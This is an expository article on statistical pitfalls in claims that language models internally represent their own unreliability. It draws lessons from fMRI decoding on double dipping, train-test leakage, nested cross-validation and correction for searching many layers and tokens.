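# Statistical pitfalls in claiming that a language model internally represents its own unreliability

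## Probes, brain decoding and the claim that a model represents its own unreliability

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries a particular piece of information. Since about 2022, researchers have used probes to argue that large language models carry a signal of their own unreliability, meaning that a model's internal activity while it works on a question predicts that its answer is, or will be, wrong. Researchers often put this more strongly and write that the model knows when it is wrong. A developer who could read such a signal could flag a bad answer even when its wording is confident.

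Neuroscientists have drawn inferences of this form from brain scans since the early 2000s, and they have found several ways a classifier can succeed without the conclusion following. Some studies tested a classifier on the same data they had used to choose what to analyse, an error called double dipping. Some searched so many places in the brain that they were almost certain to find a positive result by chance. In others, the classifier had picked up a variable that was correlated with the one of interest. Even without these errors, successful decoding doesn't show that the brain uses the information. Critics use the term "decoder's dictum" for the assumption that if information can be decoded from brain activity, the brain represents it.

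### Decoding a brain scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. When neurons in an area become more active, blood flow there increases, and the scanner detects the change in blood oxygen. The image consists of voxels, boxes of tissue a few millimetres across or less, with one number per voxel at each time point. Each number reflects the activity of a great many neurons. The signal is also slow. In *Primary sensory cortices contain distinguishable spatial patterns of activity for each sense*, where the scanner produced one image every 3 seconds, the response peaked 4 to 6 seconds after the stimulus.

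For a long time, the usual analysis smoothed these images and looked for regions whose overall activity rose or fell, and it treated fine differences between neighbouring voxels as noise. Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) uses those differences as data. *Decoding the Brain* illustrates this with a hypothetical experiment in which volunteers look, over many trials, at two striped gratings that tilt in different directions. Average activity in the visual cortex may well be the same for both gratings while the pattern across voxels differs. MVPA tests for this by training a classifier to tell from the pattern which grating the volunteer saw. In the terms of *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, each trial is an example, each voxel's signal is a feature and each grating is a class.

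The classifier is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each voxel's number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights to get as many training examples right as possible. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) explains that a classifier with many weights can fit chance patterns in its training data, and so score well on that data even if the brain patterns contain no information. Researchers therefore score it on a test set of examples it has not seen.

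Scanner time is expensive, and few experiments collect enough data to set aside one large test set. In cross-validation, the researcher instead splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. In fMRI, the parts are normally runs, the separate stretches of scanning within an experiment.

Interpreting the resulting score requires knowing what scores chance would produce. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the patterns carry no information about the label. A p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a score at least as high as the one observed. *Decoding the direction of imagined visual motion* shows a common way to estimate it. The experimenters trained a classifier to sort scans into four classes, then repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times with scrambled labels. Scrambling destroys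 any real link between pattern and label, so the 1,000 scores show the range that chance produces. If ten of them matched or exceeded the score from the real labels, the p-value would be about 0.01.

A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it leaves most other questions open. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a classifier that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It would succeed even on recordings from the retina, because any two images produce different patterns there. To show that a brain region separates cats from dogs, the experimenter has to train the classifier on some cats and dogs and test it on others. For both brains and language models, how much a decoding result supports depends on how far the test examples differ from the training examples.

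### From voxels to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list using information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bat" change if "baseball" came before it. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

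The numbers at a given layer and token position are called activations. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, or 131,072 per token. A probe uses activations as an MVPA classifier uses voxels. Researchers freeze the model, record the activations of one layer at one position over many texts, and train a classifier, usually linear, to predict a label from them. If the classifier can predict the label for texts it was not trained on, the label is decodable.

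### One study, from question to score

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the whole procedure. One of its four models was Mistral-7b-instruct, and one of its ten datasets was TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with acceptable answers to each. The model received each question without any supporting text and replied in free prose. A reply generally counted as correct if it contained the right answer before any wrong alternative. Each question thus received a label, right or wrong, that is specific to this model, since another model would miss other questions.

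They then located the tokens that give the answer itself, such as "Hartford" for the capital of Connecticut, because a reply may run to several sentences. They fitted a logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for yes-or-no labels, to the activations at that position. It computes a score s = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant, and converts the score into a probability that the answer is correct, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). They had 10,000 questions for training, set a fifth of them aside to choose the layer, and kept another 10,000 for the test.

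They measured success by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a probe scores three correct answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks the correct answer higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy can mislead because if a model answers three quarters of the questions correctly, a detector that calls every answer correct is 75% accurate, even though its AUROC is 0.5. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe can have a high AUROC while its probabilities are far off.

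The probe reached 0.85 at the answer tokens, 0.71 at the last token of the reply, and 0.76 at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The 0.76 suggests that much of the signal relates to the question.

The procedure also works on a much smaller scale. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B 800 additions of three-digit numbers and read the activations at the equals sign. They chose the sums so that the model got the first digit wrong in half of them. For each of the 26 layers, they trained detectors on 70% of the sums and tested them on the rest. Several detectors combined two probes, one for the digit the model was about to write and one for the true digit, and flagged an error when the two disagreed. The detectors did little better than guessing in the early layers, but most passed 90% accuracy in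 the late layers.

### The founding claims

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) contributed much to the idea that a model knows when it is wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being correct, and P(IK), for "I know", which is predicted from the question alone. P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out TriviaQA questions for a model with 52 billion parameters. They obtained P(IK) by retraining the entire model along with a small added output, so this AUROC reflects what a model can learn to predict about itself, not what can be read from frozen activations.

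In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) kept the language model frozen and trained a small neural network classifier on the activations of single layers to tell true statements from false ones. They report average accuracies of 71% and 83% for two language models on topics absent from the classifier's training data. A language model generated only 245 of their statements. On those, accuracy was between 56% and 64%, and between 65% and 71% after they adjusted the decision threshold.

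Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on frozen activations, using labels for the model's own free-form answers. They also had the probe choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error, and they concluded that a model can encode the right answer and still produce a wrong one.

More recent studies take the same form. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts whether the model will succeed from its activations before it starts to answer. The signal seems harder to read in models that reason at length. On GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76, with labels based on the majority of five answers.

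### Four claims in one

"The model knows when it is wrong" can mean at least four things, which need different evidence. From weaker to stronger:

1. The model's errors are decodable from its activations.
2. They are decodable beyond what the text and the output probabilities already show.
3. The model uses the signal.
4. The signal is about this model, and not about questions that are hard in general.

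The claims are ordered roughly by how much a developer would learn from each and how rarely studies have established it. The order is not strictly logical, since a signal could be specific to one model and still have no effect on its behavior.

Decodability requires an AUROC reliably above 0.5 on questions that were not used to train the probe or to choose its layer and position. Orgad and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both report such held-out scores. Even with held-out scores, a flexible classifier might compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. For example, a neural network probe that can decode both numbers at the equals sign might learn to add them. Sun and colleagues checked for this. Their probes recovered the digits of the two numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy but recovered the true sum well only in much deeper layers, so the probes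 were probably not doing the addition unaided.

To show that the activations add information, a probe has to predict errors better than signals available without looking inside the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives two such signals: solutions are wrong more often when they are long and when their tokens had low probability. In the TriviaQA experiment with Mistral, the probe scored 0.85 and the best score from output probabilities was 0.75. With Llama 3 8B the gap was smaller, at 0.83 and 0.79. When Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, most of its advantage over output probabilities disappeared.

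A high score can look like hidden knowledge until someone makes this comparison. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A probe at layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. But the gap between "yes" and "no" in the model's own output scores, with no probe and no training, already gave 0.887. Most of the information had reached the output and got lost only in the final choice of a word. (The label there is the validity of a conclusion, not an error by the model, but the comparison is the one an error probe needs.)

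Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires a causal test, which an AUROC does not provide. The researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently, for instance by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then showed it each answer again and asked whether it was correct. The model endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Activations at the line break just after the answer predicted this verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of output probabilities, stated confidence and actual correctness. When they corrupted the information about the answer, patching at the line break was enough to restore error detection.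 Activations at some later positions also predicted the verdict well but were not causally relevant. This is good evidence that the model uses the information at the line break, but the 0.986 measures how well activations there predict the model's verdict, which is often wrong.

It is hardest of the four to establish that the signal is about the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues recognized that their classifier might have learned how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two models of the same design trained on different text, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only model A got right. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they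 are small.

A more direct test compares how well a model's correctness can be predicted from its own activations and from those of another model that reads the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of similar size in *Masked by Consensus*. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success largely predicts the other's. On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% in factual tasks and none in mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a more discouraging result. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did. On this evidence, some self-specific signal probably exists for factual recall, but it accounts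 for a small part of what error probes detect.

### Brain data and model data

Lessons from brain imaging apply to language models only to the extent that the data are similar. *Neural representation of three-dimensional acoustic space in the human temporal lobe* obtained 128 response images per volunteer from eight runs. The study of imagined motion kept 1,000 voxels per region after selection, so a classifier in such work can easily have more weights than examples. By contrast, Orgad and colleagues had 10,000 training questions for each dataset that was large enough.

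| | fMRI | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Large: blood flow is a slow stand-in for neural activity, and head movement and scanner drift add error | Practically none in the measurement; chance enters through the choice of questions and the sampling of answers |
| Samples against dimensions | Often a hundred or so images against a thousand or more voxels | Often thousands of questions against a few thousand activations per layer |
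| Repeatability | The same stimulus gives a different response each time | The same text gives the same activations, apart from rounding |
| Access to every unit | No: each voxel pools many neurons | Yes, for anyone who has the model's weights |
| Freedom to intervene | Slight and imprecise, for example magnetic stimulation | Nearly complete: researchers can overwrite any activation |
| Number of "subjects" | Often a dozen or more volunteers | Often one to four models |

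The difference in sample size affects how useful a p-value is. If a classifier has no information, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)), where m and n are the numbers of examples in the two classes. For 128 independent images in two equal classes, this is about 0.05, so chance could easily produce a score of 0.55. For 10,000 test questions, half of them answered correctly, it is about 0.006, and even 0.52 is statistically significant. Chance is therefore a serious alternative explanation in a typical fMRI experiment but an unlikely one in a large probing study with one fixed probe, where the remaining alternatives are variables correlated with error. Smaller probing studies have the same problem as fMRI studies. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained on 560 sums, fewer than the roughly 2,300 activations in one layer of their model.

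The last row of the table shows a weakness in the language-model studies. Testing one model on ten thousand questions is like running ten thousand trials with one volunteer. It can establish a result about that model very firmly, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for other models.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, traced probing back to brain decoding and argued that the choice of probe should depend on the goal of the research. If the goal is to find out whether a feature is predictable at all, the classifier can be as complex as needed. If it is to find out whether later layers could easily read the feature, the classifier should resemble what those layers compute. Neuroscientists often use a linear classifier for this reason, but most steps between the layers of a language model are not linear, so the choice needs a justification.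 If the goal is to find out whether the network uses the feature, a probe can only show where to intervene. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) later argued more broadly for applying the methods of neuroscience, and its knowledge of pitfalls, to artificial networks.

The definition by Ivanova and colleagues, written a year before the work on P(IK), assumes that a probe predicts features independent of the system under study, such as a word's part of speech. Error probes do not meet this assumption, because whether an answer is wrong depends on the model that gave it. The label therefore correlates with whatever else varies when a model fails, including the difficulty of the question, the length of the answer and the output probabilities, and a probe may pick up any of these.

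## Selecting and testing on the same data

A probe's score on held-out examples is accurate only if those examples influenced neither its training nor the choices researchers usually make beforehand, such as which voxels, neurons or layers to analyse. If the test examples influence those choices, a classifier can score far above chance on data that contain no information. This error is called double dipping or circular analysis, and the standard account is *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues.

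### Double dipping in brain imaging

The crudest version of this error is to score a classifier on its own training data. Suppose an experiment yields 100 brain patterns, 50 for each of two stimuli, from a region of 100 voxels. A linear classifier needs weights w and a constant b that make w·x + b positive for every pattern x from the first stimulus and negative for every pattern from the second. Requiring these values to be exactly +1 and −1 gives 100 linear equations in 101 unknowns (the 100 weights and b). These equations have a solution however the patterns are labeled, unless the patterns are related in some special way, such as two being identical. The classifier therefore reaches 100% accuracy even on pure noise.

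A threshold separates any two points on a line, and a straight line separates any one of three points in a plane from the other two, as long as the three don't lie in a row. In general, a flat boundary in n − 1 dimensions, called a hyperplane, can divide n points into any two groups. Probes often have enough inputs to divide their training examples this way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, which will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is a signal.

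Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no neuroscience paper that had tested a classifier on the same data used to train it. The common mistake was to choose the voxels using all the data and only then split the data into training and test sets. Choosing voxels amounts to giving some a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero, so it can fit noise just as training can.

They demonstrated this with scans of the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. Volunteers looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the runs to select voxels, keeping every voxel that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They assigned the odd runs to training and the even runs to testing only after this selection. The classifier decoded both the object's category and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy.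 But when they put random numbers through the same analysis, they got equivalent results.

They then chose the voxels without using the test data. Accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding fell to about 75% but stayed significant. The original category finding was therefore real and the task finding was an artefact, although both had looked equally strong.

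A second demonstration shows that the error can occur even when the selection step is corrected for multiple comparisons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a scan in which a region of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting for the number of voxels tested. Some voxels at its edge were selected only because noise had raised their response to A. When they then compared A with B inside the selected region, where the true difference was zero, they found a significant difference at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about five expected from a valid test.

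To see how common the practice was, they read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%) and too little detail to judge in another 20. Because the distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may not rest on the distorted result, they did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong. Ten years later, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) listed circular analysis among well-known mistakes that still appear in journals.

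Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, found the same problem behind reported correlations between brain activity and personality. They estimated that, because both measurements are unreliable, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.75 at most, yet many papers reported higher ones. Of 53 papers whose authors supplied details, 28 had picked voxels because they correlated with the trait and then reported the correlation from the same data. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In a small sample, only a correlation that chance has greatly exaggerated can pass a strict threshold. If Yarkoni is right, the many probing studies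 that use thousands of examples should avoid much of this inflation.

### A probe on 100,000 noise neurons

Researchers can easily make the same error with a language model. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's layers, with one activation per token. Suppose a researcher records 100,000 neurons while a model gives 200 answers, half of them right and half wrong, and every activation is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any probe therefore has a true AUROC of 0.5 on new answers. The researcher keeps the 50 neurons whose average activation differs most between right and wrong answers, then splits the answers into a training half and a test half, each with 50 right and 50 wrong answers.

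1. For a typical neuron, the difference between its average on 100 right answers and its average on 100 wrong ones is not exactly zero. It varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.141.
2. Fifty out of 100,000 is the most extreme 0.05%. In a normal distribution, those values lie at least 3.5 standard deviations from zero and on average about 3.74. The chosen neurons therefore show a spurious difference of about 3.74 × 0.141 = 0.53.
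3. The researcher measured that difference over all 200 answers, so it is present in both halves. A neuron that is more active for right answers in the training half will almost certainly be more active for right answers in the test half too.
4. The probe learns from the training half which way each neuron leans, and adds the neurons up. Over 50 independent neurons, the difference between right and wrong answers grows 50-fold while the noise grows only √50-fold. The total separation is 50 × 0.53/√50, or about 3.7 standard deviations.

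A separation of d standard deviations between two normal distributions gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For d = 3.7, this is above 0.99. A real probe does slightly worse because it estimates its weights from 100 answers. If it weights each neuron by the difference seen in the training half, the separation is about 3.4 and the AUROC is 0.99.

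The researcher trained the probe only on the training half of the data but used answers from both halves to choose the neurons. If the researcher had chosen the neurons using only the training half, those neurons would have shown an even larger spurious difference there, about 0.75, and none on average in the test half. The AUROC would then have varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

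### Selective neurons in 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured this kind of inflation in real models. They audited four claimed parallels between language models and brains in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One was "concept neurons", single neurons that respond selectively to a concept such as Paris. They measured selectivity by d′, the distance in standard deviations between a neuron's responses to the concept and its responses to other material. In one representative model, d′ was about 6 on the data used to pick the neurons and about 2 on held-out data, where several concepts scored below a baseline of made-up concepts.

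For normally distributed responses, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, so some of the neurons were probably selective. But anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought that responses to the two kinds of material almost never overlapped.

The audit also found a selection problem that held-out data cannot solve, because the criterion used to rank neurons can affect which kinds are found. Some neurons in animal brains have a bell-shaped response curve, responding most to one particular number and less to its neighbours. Others respond more as the number grows. To see which kind language models have, Wu and colleagues recorded neurons while models read the numbers 1 to 40. In all 17 models, the neuron that best tracked number did so strongly on held-out numbers, with a correlation between 0.68 and 0.98. When they ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted their responses,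 the top neurons all had steadily rising or falling curves. When they used a criterion that also allows for a peak in the middle, they found neurons with bell-shaped curves in every model. These were common among the top 30 neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, but rare or absent among the top 30 in the Qwen models.

The first ranking was unlikely to find a bell-shaped neuron, because a straight line fits a peak badly. The curves it did find were real and would replicate on new data, but the conclusion that models represent numbers only in this way was wrong. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this selective reporting of accurate results. They treat it as a separate problem from double dipping, and one that may have no general solution. A probing study has the same problem if it keeps only neurons that correlate linearly with error and then reports that the model represents error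 linearly.

One of the four parallels held up in every model. A linear probe on the activations at a city's name could predict the city's latitude and longitude, explaining 43% to 68% of the variance in held-out cities. Wu and colleagues say this parallel held up because testing it involved neither selecting neurons nor intervening on the model, and they conclude that rigour makes no difference to pure decoding. That conclusion is too strong, because a study that selects nothing can still get an inflated score if its training and test examples are related.

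### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage means that information about the test examples reaches the classifier through the training data, even if no example appears in both. In fMRI, this usually happens because noise in the signal drifts slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart share much of it. If a researcher puts alternate scans in the training and test sets, the classifier can exploit the shared noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore recommend assigning each run entirely to one set or the other.

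*Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* reports that researchers in a newer field, which uses language models' activations to predict brain recordings, have not always followed this advice. Across many models and three neural datasets, it finds that shuffled train-test splits, which divide neighbouring moments between the two sets, have led to many influential but unreliable results.

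Shuffling the examples in a probing study can be unsafe, even though a language model's activations do not drift over time. Question datasets may contain related examples, such as several answers to one question, several questions about one person, or many versions of one template.

In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) had two models answer each question ten times and trained detectors to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones, meaning fluent but false ones. If a researcher assigns each answer at random to the training set with probability 0.75, and otherwise to the test set, a question appears in only one set if all ten answers go the same way. The chance that it appears in both is therefore 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or 94%, and in their data the overlap was between 92.6% and 95.7%. A detector can then do well by learning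 which questions the model tended to get right.

Changing only the split changed AUROC substantially. On a set of search-engine questions, HARP, a published detector that reads the model's final layer, scored 0.68 when all the answers to a question were kept in the same set and 0.81 when they could be divided between the training and test sets. Sharma and colleagues' own detector rose from 0.79 to 0.91 on the same questions. The released code for HARP splits by answer, and the code for a second published detector splits in a similar way. Both kinds of split produce training and test sets of nearly the same size, so a reader cannot tell from a results table which one a study used.

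Putting related questions in both the training and test sets can also inflate a probe's score. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, used a dataset with several questions about each of many scientists. With a Llama model, a probe for correct answers had an AUROC of 0.765 when they kept all the questions about a scientist on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when they split questions at random. The figures were 0.68 and 0.87 for a Mistral model, and 0.71 and 0.86 for a Qwen model. The first figure in each pair comes from cross-validation and the second from separate held-out sets, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but the gaps are large, and a scientist's name is an obvious cue for a probe to use.

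Leakage can also push a score below chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect when a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. The data came in pairs of near-identical examples, one with a conflict and one without. A random split often put one example in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. At layer 8 the probe's accuracy was 24%, because it gave test items the labels of their near-copies. When Yen kept the pairs together, accuracy was 56%. A researcher can tell from a score well below chance that something is wrong, but leakage between items with the same label raises the score and is easily mistaken for success.

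### Nested cross-validation and held-out groups

The remedy is to treat every choice that depends on the labels as part of training. With plenty of data, this takes three sets: one to train the probes, one to choose among them, and one to score the chosen probe once. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) chooses a layer this way. It splits the original training data 80/20, picks the layer whose probe does best on the 20%, refits the probe on all the training data, and scores it once on the test set.

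With less data, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which runs a second cross-validation inside each round of an ordinary one. This inner loop uses only the round's training data to choose the layer, the neurons and settings such as how strongly to penalise large weights. The researcher then trains a probe with those choices on all of the round's training data and scores it on the part left out. The chosen layer or neurons may differ between rounds, which makes the result awkward to describe. The final score measures the whole procedure, including the selection, rather than any single probe.

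To avoid leakage, the researcher keeps all examples that share a feature, such as a question, a person or a template, on the same side of every split, in both the inner and outer loops of nested cross-validation.

A test with scrambled labels also has to repeat the selection using those labels. In the noise-neuron example, a researcher who scrambled the labels only after choosing the 50 neurons would get scores around 0.5 and wrongly conclude that 0.99 was highly significant. Scrambling them before the selection would also produce scores near 0.99, which would reveal the error. *From Behavior to Mechanism* chooses its penalty by nested cross-validation and correctly reruns the entire procedure 200 times per layer on scrambled labels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly advise running a complete analysis on random data, though they warn that finding no spurious effect doesn't prove the analysis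 sound.

Recent work on language models varies in how far it separates selection from testing. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) summarises each model partly by its peak accuracy, the highest test accuracy at any layer, which uses the test set to pick the layer. It also gives the average over all layers, which involves no such choice. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) chooses settings on two random seeds and scores them on a third, but discloses that it fixed the settings for its main analysis after looking at the results of the sweep. Sharma and colleagues used the same nine layers throughout to avoid tuning the layers to each dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, these layers scored 0.894, whereas an earlier set of nine would have scored 0.916.

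### When the bias is large and when it is trivial

Nested cross-validation sometimes barely changes the score. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the study of valid and invalid conclusions, held out whole logical structures and chose the layer inside each fold. The nested score was within 0.001 of the ordinary one, and the procedure selected the same layer in all 30 folds.

Its authors had only a few dozen layers to choose from and 1,200 trials to choose with. The bias from selection depends on how many options there are, how much their scores vary by chance, and how many of them the researcher combines. Take 32 layers with no signal whose scores vary independently. With 10,000 test questions, picking the best layer on the test set raises the expected AUROC from 0.50 to only about 0.51. With 100 test questions it raises it to about 0.62. Layers in a real model are far from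 independent, which shrinks the bias further. In one of Sharma and colleagues' experiments, 15 consecutive middle layers all scored between 0.856 and 0.879. (Whether a study has searched so many layers that some will pass a significance test is a related question with its own corrections.)

The choice of layer matters more when researchers test a probe on a small set of unfamiliar data. When Yen applied the conflict probe to 170 claims of a different kind, its AUROC was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28. A researcher who chose the layer after seeing those scores could report either near-chance or near-perfect performance.

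Choosing individual neurons on the test data is much riskier than choosing a layer, because there are so many neurons and their chance differences add up. If the researcher in the noise example had 10,000 answers instead of 200, the spurious difference per neuron would shrink from 0.53 to 0.075 standard deviations, but the same procedure would still give an AUROC of about 0.63. With that many test answers, 0.63 would be highly significant by the usual test. Yarkoni's point about sample size therefore applies to choosing a layer, where a large sample makes the bias harmless, but not to choosing neurons.

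The effect of leakage is harder to predict, because it depends on what the related examples share and on whether the classifier can use it. In Tong and colleagues' study, keeping each person's examples on the same side of the split lowered the hidden-state probe's score by 14 points. It lowered the score by only one point for another detector, which measures how the model's answer shifts when certain keywords are removed. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect corrupted reasoning in five models, and found that keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Detection was nearly perfect with either split, so leakage had little room to inflate the score, but this could be confirmed only by running the grouped split.

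### How the safeguard carries over

The safeguard also works for language models, and is in one respect easier to apply. Splitting the data reduces statistical power, which brain-imaging studies can rarely spare, but researchers probing a language model can often collect another thousand questions for little more than the cost of running the model. A researcher who has selected and tested a probe on the same data can usually repair the result by keeping the probe, its neurons and its layer fixed and scoring it on new questions.

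An error probe has to be tested on new questions, whereas an fMRI experimenter can get a valid new test set by showing the same pictures to the same volunteers again, because the noise in the second scan is new. Running a language model on the same question again adds no new data, because the activations don't change. Sampling new answers to old questions is the closest equivalent to a second scan, but splitting the data that way inflated the detectors' scores by up to 13 points.

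Probing studies also have no ready-made unit for splitting the data, equivalent to the scanner run in brain imaging. The right group might be a question, a person, a template or a source document, and choosing it requires knowing how the dataset was built. I expect most remaining errors in probing studies to come from failing to group the data correctly, because studies now routinely use a separate test set but don't routinely split the data by group.

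## Searching and pooling layers and tokens until something is decodable

A language model has activations at every layer and token, and few probing studies look at only one place. Trying probes in many places and reporting the best score makes a chance success more likely, even if the researcher keeps training and test data apart. The researcher can avoid the search by feeding many layers or tokens to a single probe, but a good score then no longer shows where the signal is. Neuroscientists had both problems with brain scans.

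### The dead salmon

The best-known warning about searching is Bennett, Baird and colleagues' *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. In 2009 they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared every voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of three or more. This analysis found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

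A threshold of 0.001 applies to each voxel separately. In a typical fMRI volume, about 60,000 voxels lie in the human brain. If none of them responded to the task, about 60 would still pass the threshold. After Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel in the salmon was significant, even when they relaxed the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

One kind of correction for multiple testing controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. Another controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. A researcher who claims that errors are decodable somewhere in a model needs to control the family-wise rate, because one false positive is enough to make that claim wrong.

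Software for both corrections was widely available, but many researchers did not use it. In the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, between 60% and 75% of the fMRI papers with a standard analysis had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had done so. Bennett and colleagues distinguish this error from double dipping, which exaggerates the effect in the voxels a researcher has selected. Uncorrected testing lets in voxels that have no effect.

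*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a language model. Its subject was BERT, an early and fairly small model, with all its weights set at random, so that it had learned nothing. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many combinations of a layer and a direction in that layer's activations for a correlation with the sentence's sentiment. Some combinations passed p < 0.05. The experimenters left out the correction on purpose, and they expect these correlations to disappear once it is applied. (Probes on random networks can also succeed for reasons other than chance, which no correction for the number of tests will remove.)

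### The best of 160 probes

We can easily calculate how much a search inflates an error probe's score. Suppose a researcher has 200 test questions, half of which the model answered correctly, and uses a separate set of questions to train a probe at each combination of 32 layers and 5 token positions. Suppose also that none of these 160 combinations carries information about errors.

Each probe's AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(201/(12 × 100 × 100)), or 0.041. A single probe chosen in advance would need to score about 0.57 to be significant at p < 0.05. Out of 160 probes, about eight will reach that by chance. If their scores are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰, which is above 99.9%. The largest of 160 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the researcher can expect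 a best AUROC of 0.5 + 2.67 × 0.041, or 0.61.

With 5,000 test questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.008 and the expected best score falls to 0.52. Keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% means accepting the best score only if it exceeds about 0.64 with 200 questions, or 0.53 with 5,000.

Trying more options inflates the best score far less than using a small test set does. If the researcher also tries three ways of combining tokens and four kinds of probe, the search grows from 160 to 1,920 combinations, but the expected best score with 200 questions rises only from 0.61 to 0.64.

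These figures overstate the problem because the 160 scores are not independent. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so probes trained on them tend to make the same mistakes. If the 160 scores were equivalent to 20 independent ones, the best score expected by chance would be 0.58, and 0.61 would be enough for significance.

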